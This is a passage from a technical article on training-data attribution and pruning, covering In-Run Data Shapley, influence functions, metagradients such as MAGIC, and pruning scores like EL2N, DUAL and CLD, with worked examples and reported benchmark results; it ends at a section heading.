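Suppose a model has one parameter, its estimate of a temperature, which starts at 0. Two thermometer readings, A and B, are both 10 degrees, and so is the correct answer used for validation. The loss is half the squared error, so it starts at 50, its gradient is the estimate minus 10, and its curvature is 1. The learning rate is 0.5, so each step halves the remaining error. Training takes one step on A, then two on B.

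| Step | Reading | Estimate afterwards | Validation loss afterwards | First-order credit | Second-order credit | Rise in final loss if this step is skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | 12.50 | 50.00 | 37.50 | 2.34 |
| 2 | B | 7.5 | 3.13 | 12.50 | 9.38 | 2.34 |
| 3 | B | 8.75 | 0.78 | 3.13 | 2.34 | 2.34 |

The second-order credits add up to 49.22, exactly the reduction from 50 to 0.78. The first-order credits add up to 65.63, which is too much because the learning rate is so large that the gradient changes considerably within a step.

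All three steps have the same effect on the final loss, since skipping any one of them leaves two halvings instead of three. But the first step gets sixteen times as much credit as the third. The running total ranks A (37.50) above B (11.72), even though B has the larger leave-one-out effect. Training without B would raise the final loss by 11.72, compared with only 2.34 for training without A.

A's credit correctly records that the loss fell by 37.50 when the model trained on A. Without A, however, the steps on B would have started from a larger error and made most of the same improvement. In-Run Data Shapley doesn't account for this, because it calculates each step's credit from the parameters reached in the real run, which included A. If training continued with ten more steps on B, A's effect on the final loss would shrink to almost nothing, but its credit would still be 37.50.

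The overlap term doesn't solve the problem because it covers only examples in the same batch. When the copies are in separate batches, the earlier one gets more credit. If A and B had both been in the first batch, the estimate would have gone straight to 10 and each would have received a credit of 25.

### What the credits show in language-model pretraining

Computing a separate gradient for every example would normally make training many times slower. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a shortcut for linear layers. In these layers, an example's gradient is the product of two much shorter vectors, the layer's input and an error signal, so the dot product of two gradients equals the dot product of the inputs times the dot product of the error signals. In the simplest case, where each example has one input vector, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs two dot products of 1,000-entry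 vectors instead of one dot product of million-entry vectors. With the shortcut, training took barely longer than usual when computing first-order credits and about twice as long when computing second-order credits.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, trained on the parts of the Pile without copyright restrictions. In one experiment, they used a mathematical text as validation data and added up the credit for each source of training data over the first 10,000 iterations. Each source's share of the credit changed rapidly at first and then stabilized. Papers from arXiv, many of which cover mathematics, physics and computer science, received a much larger share of the credit than their share of the dataset. General web pages had a positive value for the first few iterations, then quickly turned negative and settled near zero. From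 this, they infer that general text helps at first by teaching grammar and common knowledge.

A score from the first few iterations would therefore have been misleading about web pages. A somewhat later score might have been a good guide to the rest of those 10,000 iterations, at least for whole sources. But according to the paper, pretraining lasted 500,000 iterations, so even the stable period falls within the first 2 per cent.

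The average credit per text also shrank towards zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that data used later contributes less to performance, which is true of immediate loss reductions. But shrinking credits are poor evidence that early data matters more to the final model. In the thermometer example, the credits also shrink from step to step, although every step matters equally to the final model. For Pythia, average influence on the final model rose again later in training.

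In another experiment, the researchers used the credits to clean a random part of the Pile containing about 10 billion tokens (words or word fragments). They computed the credits during a run of 20,000 iterations, and about 16 per cent of the texts had negative second-order values. After they removed these texts and trained again, the model reached a test loss of 3.75 in around 25 per cent fewer iterations. Removing texts with negative influence-function scores also sped up training, but slightly less.

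This result is relevant to early gradients because about one measurement per text was enough to pick out a group whose removal helped. The run used 16 blocks of 1,024 tokens per iteration, or about 320,000 blocks out of nearly 10 million, so few blocks can have appeared more than once. For most texts, the "running total" was therefore a single gradient alignment, measured when the model trained on the text and adjusted for overlap within the batch. The experiment doesn't show whether these measurements ranked individual texts correctly.

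The credits reflect meaning as well as wording. When a validation text covered a similar topic to a training text but in different words, the training text ranked on average about 142nd of 320,000 by second-order value, 292nd by influence function, and about 20,900th by BM25, a standard search method based on shared words.

### Credits for models trained with Adam

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 with AdamW but computed the credits as if training had used SGD. Adam's separate step sizes for each parameter can change how the examples rank. Suppose the validation gradient is (1, 1) and two training examples have gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1). Under SGD, the first example gets three times as much credit as the second. If Adam divides the first entry by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, the gradients become (0.3, 0) and (0, 1), and the second example gets more credit.

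*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives credits that include this scaling. The formula has one term for the momentum from earlier steps, which is the same for every example in a batch, and another for the example's own rescaled gradient. It treats the optimizer's running averages as fixed at each step, so it leaves out the example's effect on the size of later steps. Computing the credits slowed GPT-2 training by only about 5 per cent.

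The paper's abstract reports a correlation of about 0.11 between SGD-based scores and true contributions under Adam. Ding and colleagues also estimated Shapley values by retraining on subsets of the data, once with SGD and once with Adam, and the two sets of values had a correlation of 0.06. This compares two ways of training a model, and such estimates also vary between runs with the same optimizer. Without a comparison of two Adam runs, it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement is due to the optimizer. In a test within a single Adam run, the researchers compared both formulas with the change in loss from an actual one-step Adam update. The correlations were much higher, at 0.84 for the SGD formula and more than 0.99 for the Adam formula.

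The test within one run is the most relevant to the GPT-2 results, and it suggests that the SGD credits were imperfect but still informative. The SGD formula was less reliable at some learning rates, while the Adam formula's correlation stayed above 0.96 at all of them. Even that correlation covers only the immediate effect of one step. Effects on the final model are much harder to estimate, as Deng and colleagues' results with AdamW showed.

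The fast version of the Adam formula is least accurate at the start of training. It relies on an approximation that works best when updates are small compared with the optimizer's running averages. Its correlation with the exact formula was 0.98 in the main test but 0.75 over the first ten steps.

Ding and colleagues also used the credits for data pruning. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 5,000 sentences from film reviews, then retrained it without some of them. Removing the 10 per cent with the lowest credits gave 88.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.0 per cent for random removal and 85.6 per cent for removing the 10 per cent with the highest. With 30 per cent removed, the advantage over random removal was only 0.8 percentage points. The credits were totalled over all five epochs, so the experiment supports using the full total but doesn't show how well a total from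 the first epoch would have worked.

### Influence functions at the last checkpoint

Written out, the classical influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect as

$$\text{LOO}(z) \approx \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta_T)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(\theta_T, z)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the total training loss. The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum. Removing $z$ changes the slope of the training loss there, and $H^{-1}$ converts this change into a shift of the minimum. In the thermometer example, the estimate eventually settles at 10, both readings have zero gradient, and both get an influence of zero. That is correct, since either one alone would have led to the same answer.

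One can evaluate the formula at an early checkpoint, but the gradients there are still large, so the assumption of a minimum is clearly false. Even finished neural networks rarely satisfy it. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) therefore reinterpret the formula as an estimate of what would happen if training continued from the given model with and without the example. They also show that gradient alignment at the final checkpoint is a simpler estimate of the same quantity.

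Gradient alignment and influence functions were both compared with the results of actual additional training on tables, images and text. Gradient alignment was sometimes very accurate after a little more training but got worse as training went on. Influence functions had more stable accuracy but never matched gradient alignment at its best. This agrees with the propagation formula. The experiments started from finished models. A network's parameters change much faster early in training, so alignment would probably lose accuracy sooner there.

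### Differentiating through the whole run

A metagradient is the derivative of a finished model's performance with respect to a choice made before training. For data valuation, the choice is a weight $w_i$ that multiplies the loss on example $i$ throughout training. The weight is normally 1, and setting it to 0 removes the example. If $f(w)$ is the final validation loss, its derivative with respect to $w_i$ gives the effect of a tiny change in the example's weight. Multiplying this derivative by −1 estimates the effect of removing the example.

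Computing the derivative means working backwards from the final loss through every update. Hara and colleagues' backward pass does this for plain SGD. Metagradients extend it to optimizers such as Adam by including Adam's running averages, along with the parameters, in the state that each step updates.

In the thermometer example, the backward pass gives each of the three steps a value of 1.56, so A gets 1.56 and B gets 3.13. The true leave-one-out effects are 2.34 and 11.72. The backward pass therefore ranks A and B correctly, unlike the running totals, but its values are too small. The derivative is exact, and the error comes from extending it in a straight line to a weight of 0. Setting one example's weight to 0 is a large change when the training set has only two readings, and a much smaller one when it has 50,000 photographs.

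The backward pass needs every intermediate state of the run in reverse order, and saving them all takes too much storage for a large model. REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), saves only the state at the start of each of $k$ segments. It then reruns the last segment from its saved state, divides it into $k$ smaller segments, and repeats the process until it has recovered the individual steps. This works only if rerunning a segment reproduces exactly the same states. For a run of $T$ steps, REPLAY takes as much compute as $1 + \log_k T$ training runs and stores roughly $k \log_k T$ states. With 10,000 steps and $k = 10$, that is five training runs and about 40 saved states.

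*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) used REPLAY to value training data and compared the results with actual retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom removed many random subsets of the data, retrained without each one while keeping the starting parameters and data order fixed, and recorded the loss on individual test examples. MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a subset by adding up the estimates for its members. With 1 per cent of the data removed, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a small Google language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. The predictions became less accurate as the removed share rose to 20 per cent, because the straight-line extrapolation had to cover a larger change.

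These tests involve groups, and 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 is 500 photographs, but they still provide some evidence about individual scores. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, prove that if a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects, the correlation between two sets of predictions over random subsets equals the correlation between the two lists of individual scores behind them. So it would be hard to predict the effects of random subsets this well from a poor list.

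### The cost of asking about many test examples

One MAGIC calculation takes three to five times as long as training the model, about 15 minutes on a single high-end graphics processor for CIFAR-10. It calculates every training example's effect on only one outcome, so analyzing 500 test images separately would require 500 backward passes. Chen and colleagues try to avoid this by starting each pass from a weighted combination of test examples.

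Suppose three training examples have influences of (4, 1, 0) on one test image and (2, 3, 1) on another. A backward pass that starts from the sum of the two losses returns (6, 4, 1). These sums don't determine the separate influences, but several well-chosen combinations narrow them down. For each backward pass, the method also runs a forward pass through training. It then approximates each test image's influences by the closest mixture of the measured combinations.

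Chen and colleagues offer two ways of choosing the combinations. MAGE minimizes the total squared error in the influences, so test examples with large influences dominate. SPELL gives every test example equal importance and does better at predicting the results of retraining. With 500 test examples and 1 per cent of the training data removed, the average correlations with retraining were:

| Backward passes | CIFAR-10 classifier | Language model on TinyStories |
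|---|---|---|
| 50 (SPELL) | 0.335 | 0.393 |
| 100 (SPELL) | 0.454 | 0.545 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.909 | 0.995 |

SPELL beat the other low-compute methods in all these comparisons, but cutting the number of backward passes by 80 per cent roughly halved the correlation. Estimating influence accurately on each of many test examples still requires running most of the passes.

### Using metagradients to test early scores

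In a study of early gradients, the metagradient usually needs only one backward pass if the outcome is average validation loss, because that is a single number however many validation examples go into it. Computing exact leave-one-out effects for the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 would take at least 50,001 training runs. The metagradient estimates all of these effects using about as much compute as five runs.

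Metagradients can't forecast an example's effect, because the backward pass starts from the final loss, but they can provide the ground truth for checking a forecast. A researcher could record gradient lengths and alignments during the first epoch, finish training, run the backward pass, and compare how the early scores and the metagradients rank the examples. REPLAY computes each step's contribution separately before adding them up. Keeping those contributions separate would show whether the early scores predict the effect of only the early appearance of an example, of its later appearances, or of all its appearances combined.

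The main technical obstacle is that many standard training procedures are not smooth enough. A tiny change in an example's weight can change the derivative drastically, which makes the derivative a poor guide to the effect of removing the example. Small changes to the procedure often fix this, but finding them can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom describe an easier solution, which is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the resulting model as the starting point. The metagradient then assigns no value to the data used in those steps, so a study of very early gradients would have to change the training procedure instead.

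## Can scores from the first epochs pick out the examples worth keeping?

Paul and colleagues prune training data using two scores, GraNd and EL2N, which they compute from a snapshot of the model a few epochs into training, without any validation data. By comparison, scores that accumulate during training, such as In-Run Data Shapley, require a validation gradient at every step, and metagradients require a finished run.

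### A bound on one training step

The argument for GraNd concerns a single step. Let $z$ be a training example in the batch and $z^*$ any other example. As in TracIn, the first-order drop in the loss on $z^*$ is the learning rate times the dot product of $z^*$'s gradient with the sum of the batch's gradients. Taking $z$ out of the batch removes one term from that sum, so the improvement on $z^*$ changes by

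$$\eta_t \left| \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z^*) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z) \right| \;\le\; \eta_t \, \|\nabla \ell(\theta_t, z^*)\| \, \|\nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)\|$$

The inequality holds because a dot product can't exceed the product of the vectors' lengths. The first two factors on the right are the same no matter which training example is removed, so only the last factor affects the ranking. Averaging it over several runs gives the GraNd score.

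The bound guarantees that an example with a short gradient had little effect on any other example in that step, but an example with a long gradient may also have had little effect. Suppose $z^*$ has the gradient (1, 0). A training example with gradient (0, 100) has no effect on it, while one with gradient (2, 0) does, though its gradient is one-fiftieth as long. Long gradients can also cancel, as Paul and colleagues point out. If a batch contains the gradients (50, 0) and (−50, 0), dropping both examples leaves the update unchanged. The bound also ignores the propagation product, so it doesn't cover how later training alters the step's effect.

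EL2N comes from writing the gradient in terms of the network's outputs. A classifier first computes one raw number for each class, the logit $f_k$, and then converts the logits into probabilities $p_k$ that add up to 1. With the standard loss for classification, the gradient is

$$\nabla \ell = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\, \nabla f_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. If the gradients of the logits are perpendicular to one another and all have the same length $a$, then by Pythagoras

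$$\|\nabla \ell\| = a \sqrt{\sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2}$$

The square root is the EL2N score before averaging. When $a$ is also about the same for every example, EL2N and GraNd rank the examples identically, and EL2N takes less computation because it needs only the predictions. Paul and colleagues found that the approximation became accurate after a few epochs. They also found that EL2N was the better score for pruning. This counts slightly against the theory, because an approximation to GraNd shouldn't outperform it if the bound is the whole reason GraNd works.

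### Hard examples and wrong labels

EL2N can give the same score to a mislabelled example that should be removed and a correctly labelled one that may be among the most useful in the training set. The photograph from the first section, with predicted probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, scored 0.37 with the first label and 1.16 with the third. If the third label is a mistake, the photograph gets the high score even though the network's prediction is right. A correctly labelled photograph that the network misclassifies, giving 0.1 to the true class and 0.2 and 0.7 to the other two, also scores 1.16.

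The maximum score is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.414, which an example gets when the network assigns all its probability to a class other than the labelled one. *BERT on a Data Diet* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2022) lists some of the highest-scoring examples in AG News, a collection of news items sorted by topic. A report on the rapper Snoop Dogg attending an American football practice is labelled "business" and scores 1.413. A report on the kidnapping of a CNN producer in Gaza is labelled "sports" and scores almost the same. The lowest-scoring examples are routine sports reports, which score below 0.001.

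### Removing half of CIFAR-10

Paul and colleagues averaged the scores over ten runs, deleted the lowest-scoring examples, and trained four newly initialized networks on the rest. They did this for CIFAR-10, the larger CINIC-10, and CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training photographs in 100 classes.

"Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reports that removing half of CIFAR-10 using EL2N scores from a few epochs into training slightly improved test accuracy. Removing a quarter of CIFAR-100 didn't lower accuracy when the examples were chosen by EL2N, but lowered it by 1 per cent when they were chosen by averaged gradient lengths.

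The new networks took as many training steps as networks trained on the full dataset, so with half the photographs they saw each one twice as often. The experiment therefore shows that half the data can be enough, but not that pruning shortens training. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) held the number of epochs fixed instead, so half the data meant half the steps. EL2N still reached 95.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.3 per cent for the full dataset and 93.2 per cent for a random half. Training on a random half therefore kept most of the accuracy, and choosing the half by EL2N added two percentage points.

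The scores need the labels to be useful. Paul and colleagues tried three variants that ignore the label, including one that measures how far the predicted probabilities are from an even split. None worked significantly better than removing examples at random.

Scores from one architecture also worked for another. VGG13, an older convolutional network, reached the same accuracy on pruned CIFAR-10 whether the EL2N scores came from VGG13 itself or from the more modern ResNet18. Scores averaged over nine runs with different learning rates and regularization settings did as well as scores from runs with the best settings. Developers often try many settings on a new dataset anyway, and could then compute the scores with little more than one extra pass through the data.

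Scores from a single run did clearly worse than scores averaged over ten runs. Paul and colleagues suggest that averaging removes the peculiarities of particular parameters and leaves a property of the dataset. This makes averaged scores useful for preparing a dataset that many later models will share. But anyone forecasting the outcome of one run from its own early gradients has a noisier guide than the ten-run average.

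### Counting how often examples are forgotten

Paul and colleagues got the idea for GraNd after noticing that forgetting scores from only the first few epochs could already identify a lot of removable data. They then looked for a simpler quantity that might explain this.

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) introduced forgetting scores in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*. The score counts how often the network's answer for an image switches from right to wrong, checking only when the image comes up in a batch. On CIFAR-10, about 31 per cent of the images were never forgotten in any of five runs. Removing the 30 per cent with the fewest forgetting events left test accuracy about the same, and removing 35 per cent lowered it by less than 0.2 percentage points. On MNIST, they could remove 80 per cent of the images.

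Toneva and colleagues ranked examples by their number of forgetting events at various epochs and compared each ranking with the one at the end of a 200-epoch run. They judged the Spearman correlation to be good after about 25 epochs and the order to be very stable after 75. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the count at epoch 200 includes every event up to epoch 75. The learning rate also dropped to a fifth of its initial value at epoch 60, which may have reduced later forgetting. Another early signal is the number of times the network sees an example before first classifying it correctly. This number had a Spearman correlation of 0.56 with the final number of forgetting events.

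Forgetting scores are fairly consistent between runs. The average Pearson correlation between two runs was 0.89, and the correlation between two groups of five runs was 0.98. Paul and colleagues found that EL2N scores at epoch 20 correlate strongly with forgetting scores at epoch 200, and a later reproduction of their work confirmed this. Early scores can therefore help predict how hard an example will be for the network over the whole run, but a pruning experiment is needed to connect that difficulty with the example's usefulness.

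### Scores before any training

The published version of the data diet paper made the much stronger claim that pruning by GraNd scores computed before the first training step worked better than random pruning, and sometimes gave results close to those from the full dataset. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, suspected that these scores mostly reflected the input norm, which is the square root of the sum of an image's squared pixel values.

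The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier, whose logits are weighted sums of the pixels. There the gradient length is exactly

$$\|\nabla \ell\| = \sqrt{\sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2}\; \|x\|$$

where $x$ is the list of pixel values. An untrained network with ten classes typically gives each of them a probability of about 0.1. The square root is then $\sqrt{0.9^2 + 9 \times 0.1^2} \approx 0.95$ for every photograph, whatever its label. Only the size of the input still varies, and it has no obvious connection with how useful a photograph is.

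Kirsch found a strong correlation between initial GraNd scores and input size in three implementations of CIFAR-10 training. He then repeated the pruning experiment in two of them. Pruning by initial GraNd scores did about as well as pruning by input size, and neither beat removing examples at random. EL2N scores and GraNd scores from later in training worked as reported.

The original result came from a software bug. The code was meant to load the untrained network by passing step 0 to a checkpoint-loading function in the Flax library. Python treats zero as false, so the function acted as if no step had been given and loaded the latest checkpoint. The supposedly initial scores therefore came from trained networks. Paul and colleagues have since corrected the paper and withdrawn the claim, although the discussion section still includes the statement that the methods work "sometimes even at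 initialization". The bug may also affect their estimate that GraNd scores from one run have a Spearman correlation of about 0.75 with the average over ten runs, since they describe those as initial scores too.

### When the highest scorers are the wrong ones to keep

Paul and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring examples were the most useful by sorting CIFAR-10 by EL2N and training on 40 per cent of it at a time, starting from different points in the ranking. Accuracy rose as the selection moved towards higher scores, but fell at the very top. The best selection left out about 500 of the highest scorers. When the researchers gave 10 per cent of the images random labels, the best selection left out more of the top scorers. When they kept half the data and added no noise, excluding the top scorers no longer helped.

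Wrong labels can greatly reduce accuracy after pruning, because keeping the highest-scoring examples can increase the share that are mislabelled. If 10,000 of 50,000 photographs have wrong labels and all of them score in the top half, they make up 20 per cent of the full dataset but 40 per cent of the half that is kept. Cho and colleagues gave 20 per cent of CIFAR-100 wrong labels and removed half the data. Accuracy was 65.3 per cent before pruning, 58.1 per cent after random removal, and 46.9 per cent after pruning by EL2N.

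Clean labels don't protect EL2N when one removes most of the data. Cho and colleagues compared it with random removal on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They took the EL2N scores from epoch 20 and averaged them over five runs. Test accuracies in per cent were:

| Data removed | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, EL2N | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, EL2N | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, EL2N |
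|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 95.3 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| 30% | 94.4 | 95.4 | 75.2 | 77.1 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| 50% | 93.2 | 95.2 | 71.7 | 69.0 | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| 70% | 90.5 | 91.6 | 64.9 | 34.6 | 66.7 | 48.8 |
| 90% | 83.7 | 38.7 | 45.1 | 8.9 | 52.3 | 12.9 |

Pruning by EL2N score beats random removal on CIFAR-10 until somewhere between 70 and 90 per cent of the examples are removed. On CIFAR-100 it beats random removal only at 30 per cent, and on ImageNet it never does. Paul and colleagues also saw accuracy drop sharply under heavy pruning, and they think the cause is poor coverage. If only the most difficult photographs remain, the training set may be missing whole groups of ordinary ones that still appear in the test set.

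The success on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence of how well the scores work on larger datasets. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) noted that nobody had yet explored EL2N's performance on ImageNet, and that only one of the pruning scores it reviewed had tested well at that scale.

The figures also vary widely between research groups. Nagaraj, Ravikumar and Roy (2025), in *Coresets from Trajectories*, removed 90 per cent of ImageNet and obtained 45.2 per cent accuracy with EL2N and 51.2 per cent with random selection, a far smaller gap than in the table. On CIFAR-100, with the same share removed, EL2N was slightly ahead, at 35.8 per cent compared with 32.8 per cent. The two groups used different training schedules and code, and on ImageNet different networks. A score's advantage in one pruning experiment is apparently weak evidence of how it will do in another.

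### Fine-tuning a language model

Fayyaz and colleagues applied both scores to BERT, a language model that Google had trained on general text. They fine-tuned it (trained it further for a specific task) on AG News and on MNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They averaged the scores over five runs, then fine-tuned BERT on the highest-scoring 50 per cent of AG News or 70 per cent of MNLI.

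Selecting examples by their scores from the earliest steps could be worse than selecting them at random. Scores for AG News became acceptable after about 500 steps, while those for MNLI took longer. The researchers recommend waiting at least one epoch before computing EL2N or GraNd. In their main experiments, one epoch was 3,750 steps for AG News and 12,272 for MNLI.

The early scores probably failed because the highest-scoring examples had a very uneven mix of labels. Suppose a new classifier gives every pair of sentences the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Examples with the first label then score 0.73, and all others score 0.86. If the labels are equally common, keeping the highest-scoring two thirds would remove every example with the first label, even though the scores contain no information about individual sentences.

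After one epoch, the scores beat random selection on AG News, even for small subsets, but on MNLI they did worse than random selection for subsets smaller than about 60 per cent of the data. Removing a few of the highest-scoring examples helped on both tasks. BERT did better when trained on the top 70 per cent of MNLI minus the highest 4 per cent than when trained on the full dataset. Several of these top examples look like labelling errors. One pairs "you were very fortunate" with "You were very unfortunate" and is labelled as if the second followed from the first.

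Single runs were more reliable here than in the image experiments. The Spearman correlation between one run's EL2N scores and the five-run average was 0.93, although this is somewhat inflated because the average includes that run. Each run also started from the same pretrained parameters, with only the final classification layer initialized randomly, so the runs probably resemble each other more than networks trained from scratch would.

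### Adding uncertainty to difficulty

Cho and colleagues designed a score, DUAL, that separates hard examples from mislabelled ones by following predictions over several epochs. Let $\bar p_k$ be the average probability that the network gives the labelled class over ten consecutive epochs starting at epoch $k$, and $s_k$ the standard deviation of that probability over the same epochs. The score is

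$$\text{DUAL}(z) = \text{average over } k \text{ of } (1 - \bar p_k)\, s_k$$

The first factor measures difficulty and the second measures uncertainty. To illustrate, here are three photographs with a window of four epochs instead of ten:

| Photograph | Probability of the labelled class | $1 - \bar p$ | $s$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95, 0.97, 0.96, 0.98 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.0005 |
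| Hard | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.183 | 0.110 |
| Mislabelled | 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.975 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

EL2N would put the mislabelled photograph first. DUAL puts the hard one first, because the network's prediction for it keeps changing, while the wrong label on the mislabelled photograph consistently gets a low probability. This works only until the network memorizes the wrong labels, so it is better to compute the score early. In tests on CIFAR-100, a scoring period of 30 to 50 epochs worked best, and accuracy fell when the period was too long.

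DUAL is also explicitly meant to predict which examples will be most uncertain by the end of training. An earlier method, Dyn-Unc, used only the uncertainty factor and averaged it over the whole run. When Cho and colleagues computed Dyn-Unc scores at epoch 60 of a 90-epoch ImageNet run, the highest-scoring photographs were mostly fairly easy ones that the network classified confidently by the end. Harder photographs become uncertain later, so DUAL multiplies uncertainty by difficulty. This shifts the selection towards photographs that are still hard at epoch 60 and will be among the most uncertain by epoch 90. The researchers also prove, for a simplified case with two data points and a linear classifier, that DUAL switches to the more useful point sooner than uncertainty alone.

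Computing the score takes only one run, which lasts 30 epochs for CIFAR, where full training takes 200, and 60 epochs for ImageNet, where full training takes 90. On CIFAR-10, scoring the data and then training on half of it took 35.5 per cent less time than one full training run, with essentially no loss of accuracy.

When 20 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-100 were wrong, using DUAL to remove 30 per cent of the data raised accuracy from 65.3 to 75.4 per cent. One selection of half the dataset kept only 116 of the 10,000 mislabelled photographs.

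Under heavy pruning, however, DUAL by itself does little better than random selection on ImageNet and worse than random on the CIFAR datasets. Cho and colleagues therefore draw the photographs to keep at random instead of taking the top scorers. The probability of drawing each photograph depends on both its score and $\bar p$, and the more data they remove, the more they favour easy photographs. They call this Beta sampling, after the probability distribution they use to set the probabilities. With 90 per cent of ImageNet removed, accuracy was 52.3 per cent for random removal, 53.1 per cent for DUAL alone and 60.0 per cent for DUAL with Beta sampling.

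They also combined the sampling rule with other scores. With 90 per cent of the data removed, accuracies in per cent were:

| Score | CIFAR-10, top scorers | CIFAR-10, Beta sampling | CIFAR-100, top scorers | CIFAR-100, Beta sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random) | 83.7 | 83.3 | 45.1 | 51.8 |
| EL2N | 38.7 | 87.0 | 8.9 | 54.0 |
| DUAL | 55.0 | 87.1 | 34.4 | 54.5 |

The sampling rule raises EL2N from far below random selection to almost the same level as DUAL. This supports the coverage explanation and means that EL2N collapsed largely because only the top-scoring examples were kept. The scores themselves deserve limited credit, since on CIFAR-100 the sampling rule achieves 51.8 per cent without any score, and the better of the two scores adds less than three percentage points.

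### Selecting examples by correlated loss changes

Nagaraj and colleagues score examples by the correlation of loss differences (CLD), which requires neither gradients nor predicted probabilities. At each epoch they record the change in a training example's loss and the change in the average validation loss. The score is the Pearson correlation between the two series. An example scores 1 if its loss always changes by twice as much as the validation loss, or always by half as much. An example whose loss tends to rise when the validation loss falls fastest scores below zero. They compare each photograph with validation photographs of the same class and keep the highest-scoring ones in every class.

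CLD resembles gradient alignment, but the two can disagree. During a training step, the change in an example's loss is approximately the dot product of its gradient with the parameter update, and the same is true of the validation loss. The two losses can therefore move together because the same updates affect both, even if training on that example would raise the validation loss. Suppose a training example has the gradient (1, 5), the validation gradient is (1, −5), and the batch updates change only the first parameter. Both losses change by the same amount at every step, so their correlation is 1. But the gradient alignment is 1 − 25 = −24, so extra training on that example would raise the validation loss.

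CLD nonetheless did well as a pruning score. With 10 per cent of ImageNet, it gave 53.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 51.2 per cent for random selection. With half the data, the figures were 65.8 and 64.1 per cent. With three quarters, CLD's accuracy was within half a percentage point of that from the full dataset. Nagaraj and colleagues also tested DUAL, which reached only 50.8 per cent with a tenth of ImageNet, much lower than in Cho and colleagues' own experiments.

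Computing CLD from only the first 30 or 45 of 90 epochs, while still training the final models for all 90, gave nearly the same accuracy as computing it from the whole run. This is good evidence that the information the score uses is available in the first third of training, at least for choosing large groups of examples. The choice of validation set mattered more than the number of epochs used for scoring. Accuracy fell at every subset size when the validation set consisted mainly of atypical photographs, some of them mislabelled.

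EL2N selects examples with large errors, while CLD selects those whose loss follows the typical course for their class. Both can beat random selection despite favouring very different examples, which suggests that an example's value depends on what else remains in the training set. For instance, a few hard examples can be nearly useless unless the set also contains many ordinary ones.

### From groups to individual examples

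A pruning experiment measures only the accuracy of a model trained on the retained examples, so the order of examples within the retained and removed groups doesn't affect the result. Suppose a score ranks 50,000 photographs and we keep the top 25,000. Reversing the order within each half leaves the pruned dataset and the test accuracy unchanged, but the Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings is only 0.5, and the Kendall correlation is practically zero. A score can therefore give a perfect pruning result at one cut-off even if its ranking of individual photographs is mostly wrong.

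Testing several cut-offs narrows down which examples are worth keeping, but not to single examples. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Cho and colleagues, removing a random half lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, an average of about 0.00008 points per photograph removed. Accuracy varied by about 0.12 points between repeated runs, more than a thousand times as much. Comparing a few retrained models therefore can't detect individual effects of this size. Opposite effects can also offset each other, so a group whose removal leaves accuracy unchanged may contain both helpful and harmful examples.

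Toneva and colleagues came closer to testing the order of the ranking. They sorted CIFAR-10 by forgetting score and removed one block of 5,000 photographs at a time, keeping all the rest. Over most of the range, removing photographs with more forgetting events did more damage, but the damage became smaller again for the most forgotten photographs, which suggests that some of them were harmful. Because the photographs were removed in blocks, the experiment measured only their average usefulness.

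All these experiments remove an example from every epoch and retrain from new random parameters, so they concern its effect over a whole run, averaged over possible runs. They don't test whether an early score predicts influence later in the same run, or whether an example matters more when the network sees it early.

Nagaraj and colleagues tested a version of CLD much as Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC, by checking whether summed scores predicted the results of retraining on random subsets of CIFAR-10. The predictions were less accurate when each subset left out just one example. They attribute this drop to random variation between retrainings, so it doesn't show that the individual scores were wrong.

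Paul and colleagues tested EL2N more directly by comparing it with memorization values, which measure how much an example's presence in the training set affects the network's prediction for that same example. Other researchers had published these values for 1,015 photographs in CIFAR-100. Although early EL2N scores worked well for pruning, scores from epoch 20 showed no apparent correlation with the memorization values. These values don't measure an example's effect on the validation loss, but they do measure an effect of removing individual examples.

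## Do examples keep their influence ranking as training proceeds?

Testing whether a training example that mattered in epoch 2 still matters in epoch 60 requires measuring its influence several times during the same run. Xu and Wu did this for small classifiers with their Dynamic Influence Tracker, and Nishida and colleagues took a related approach with the Pythia language models.

### Dividing influence into windows

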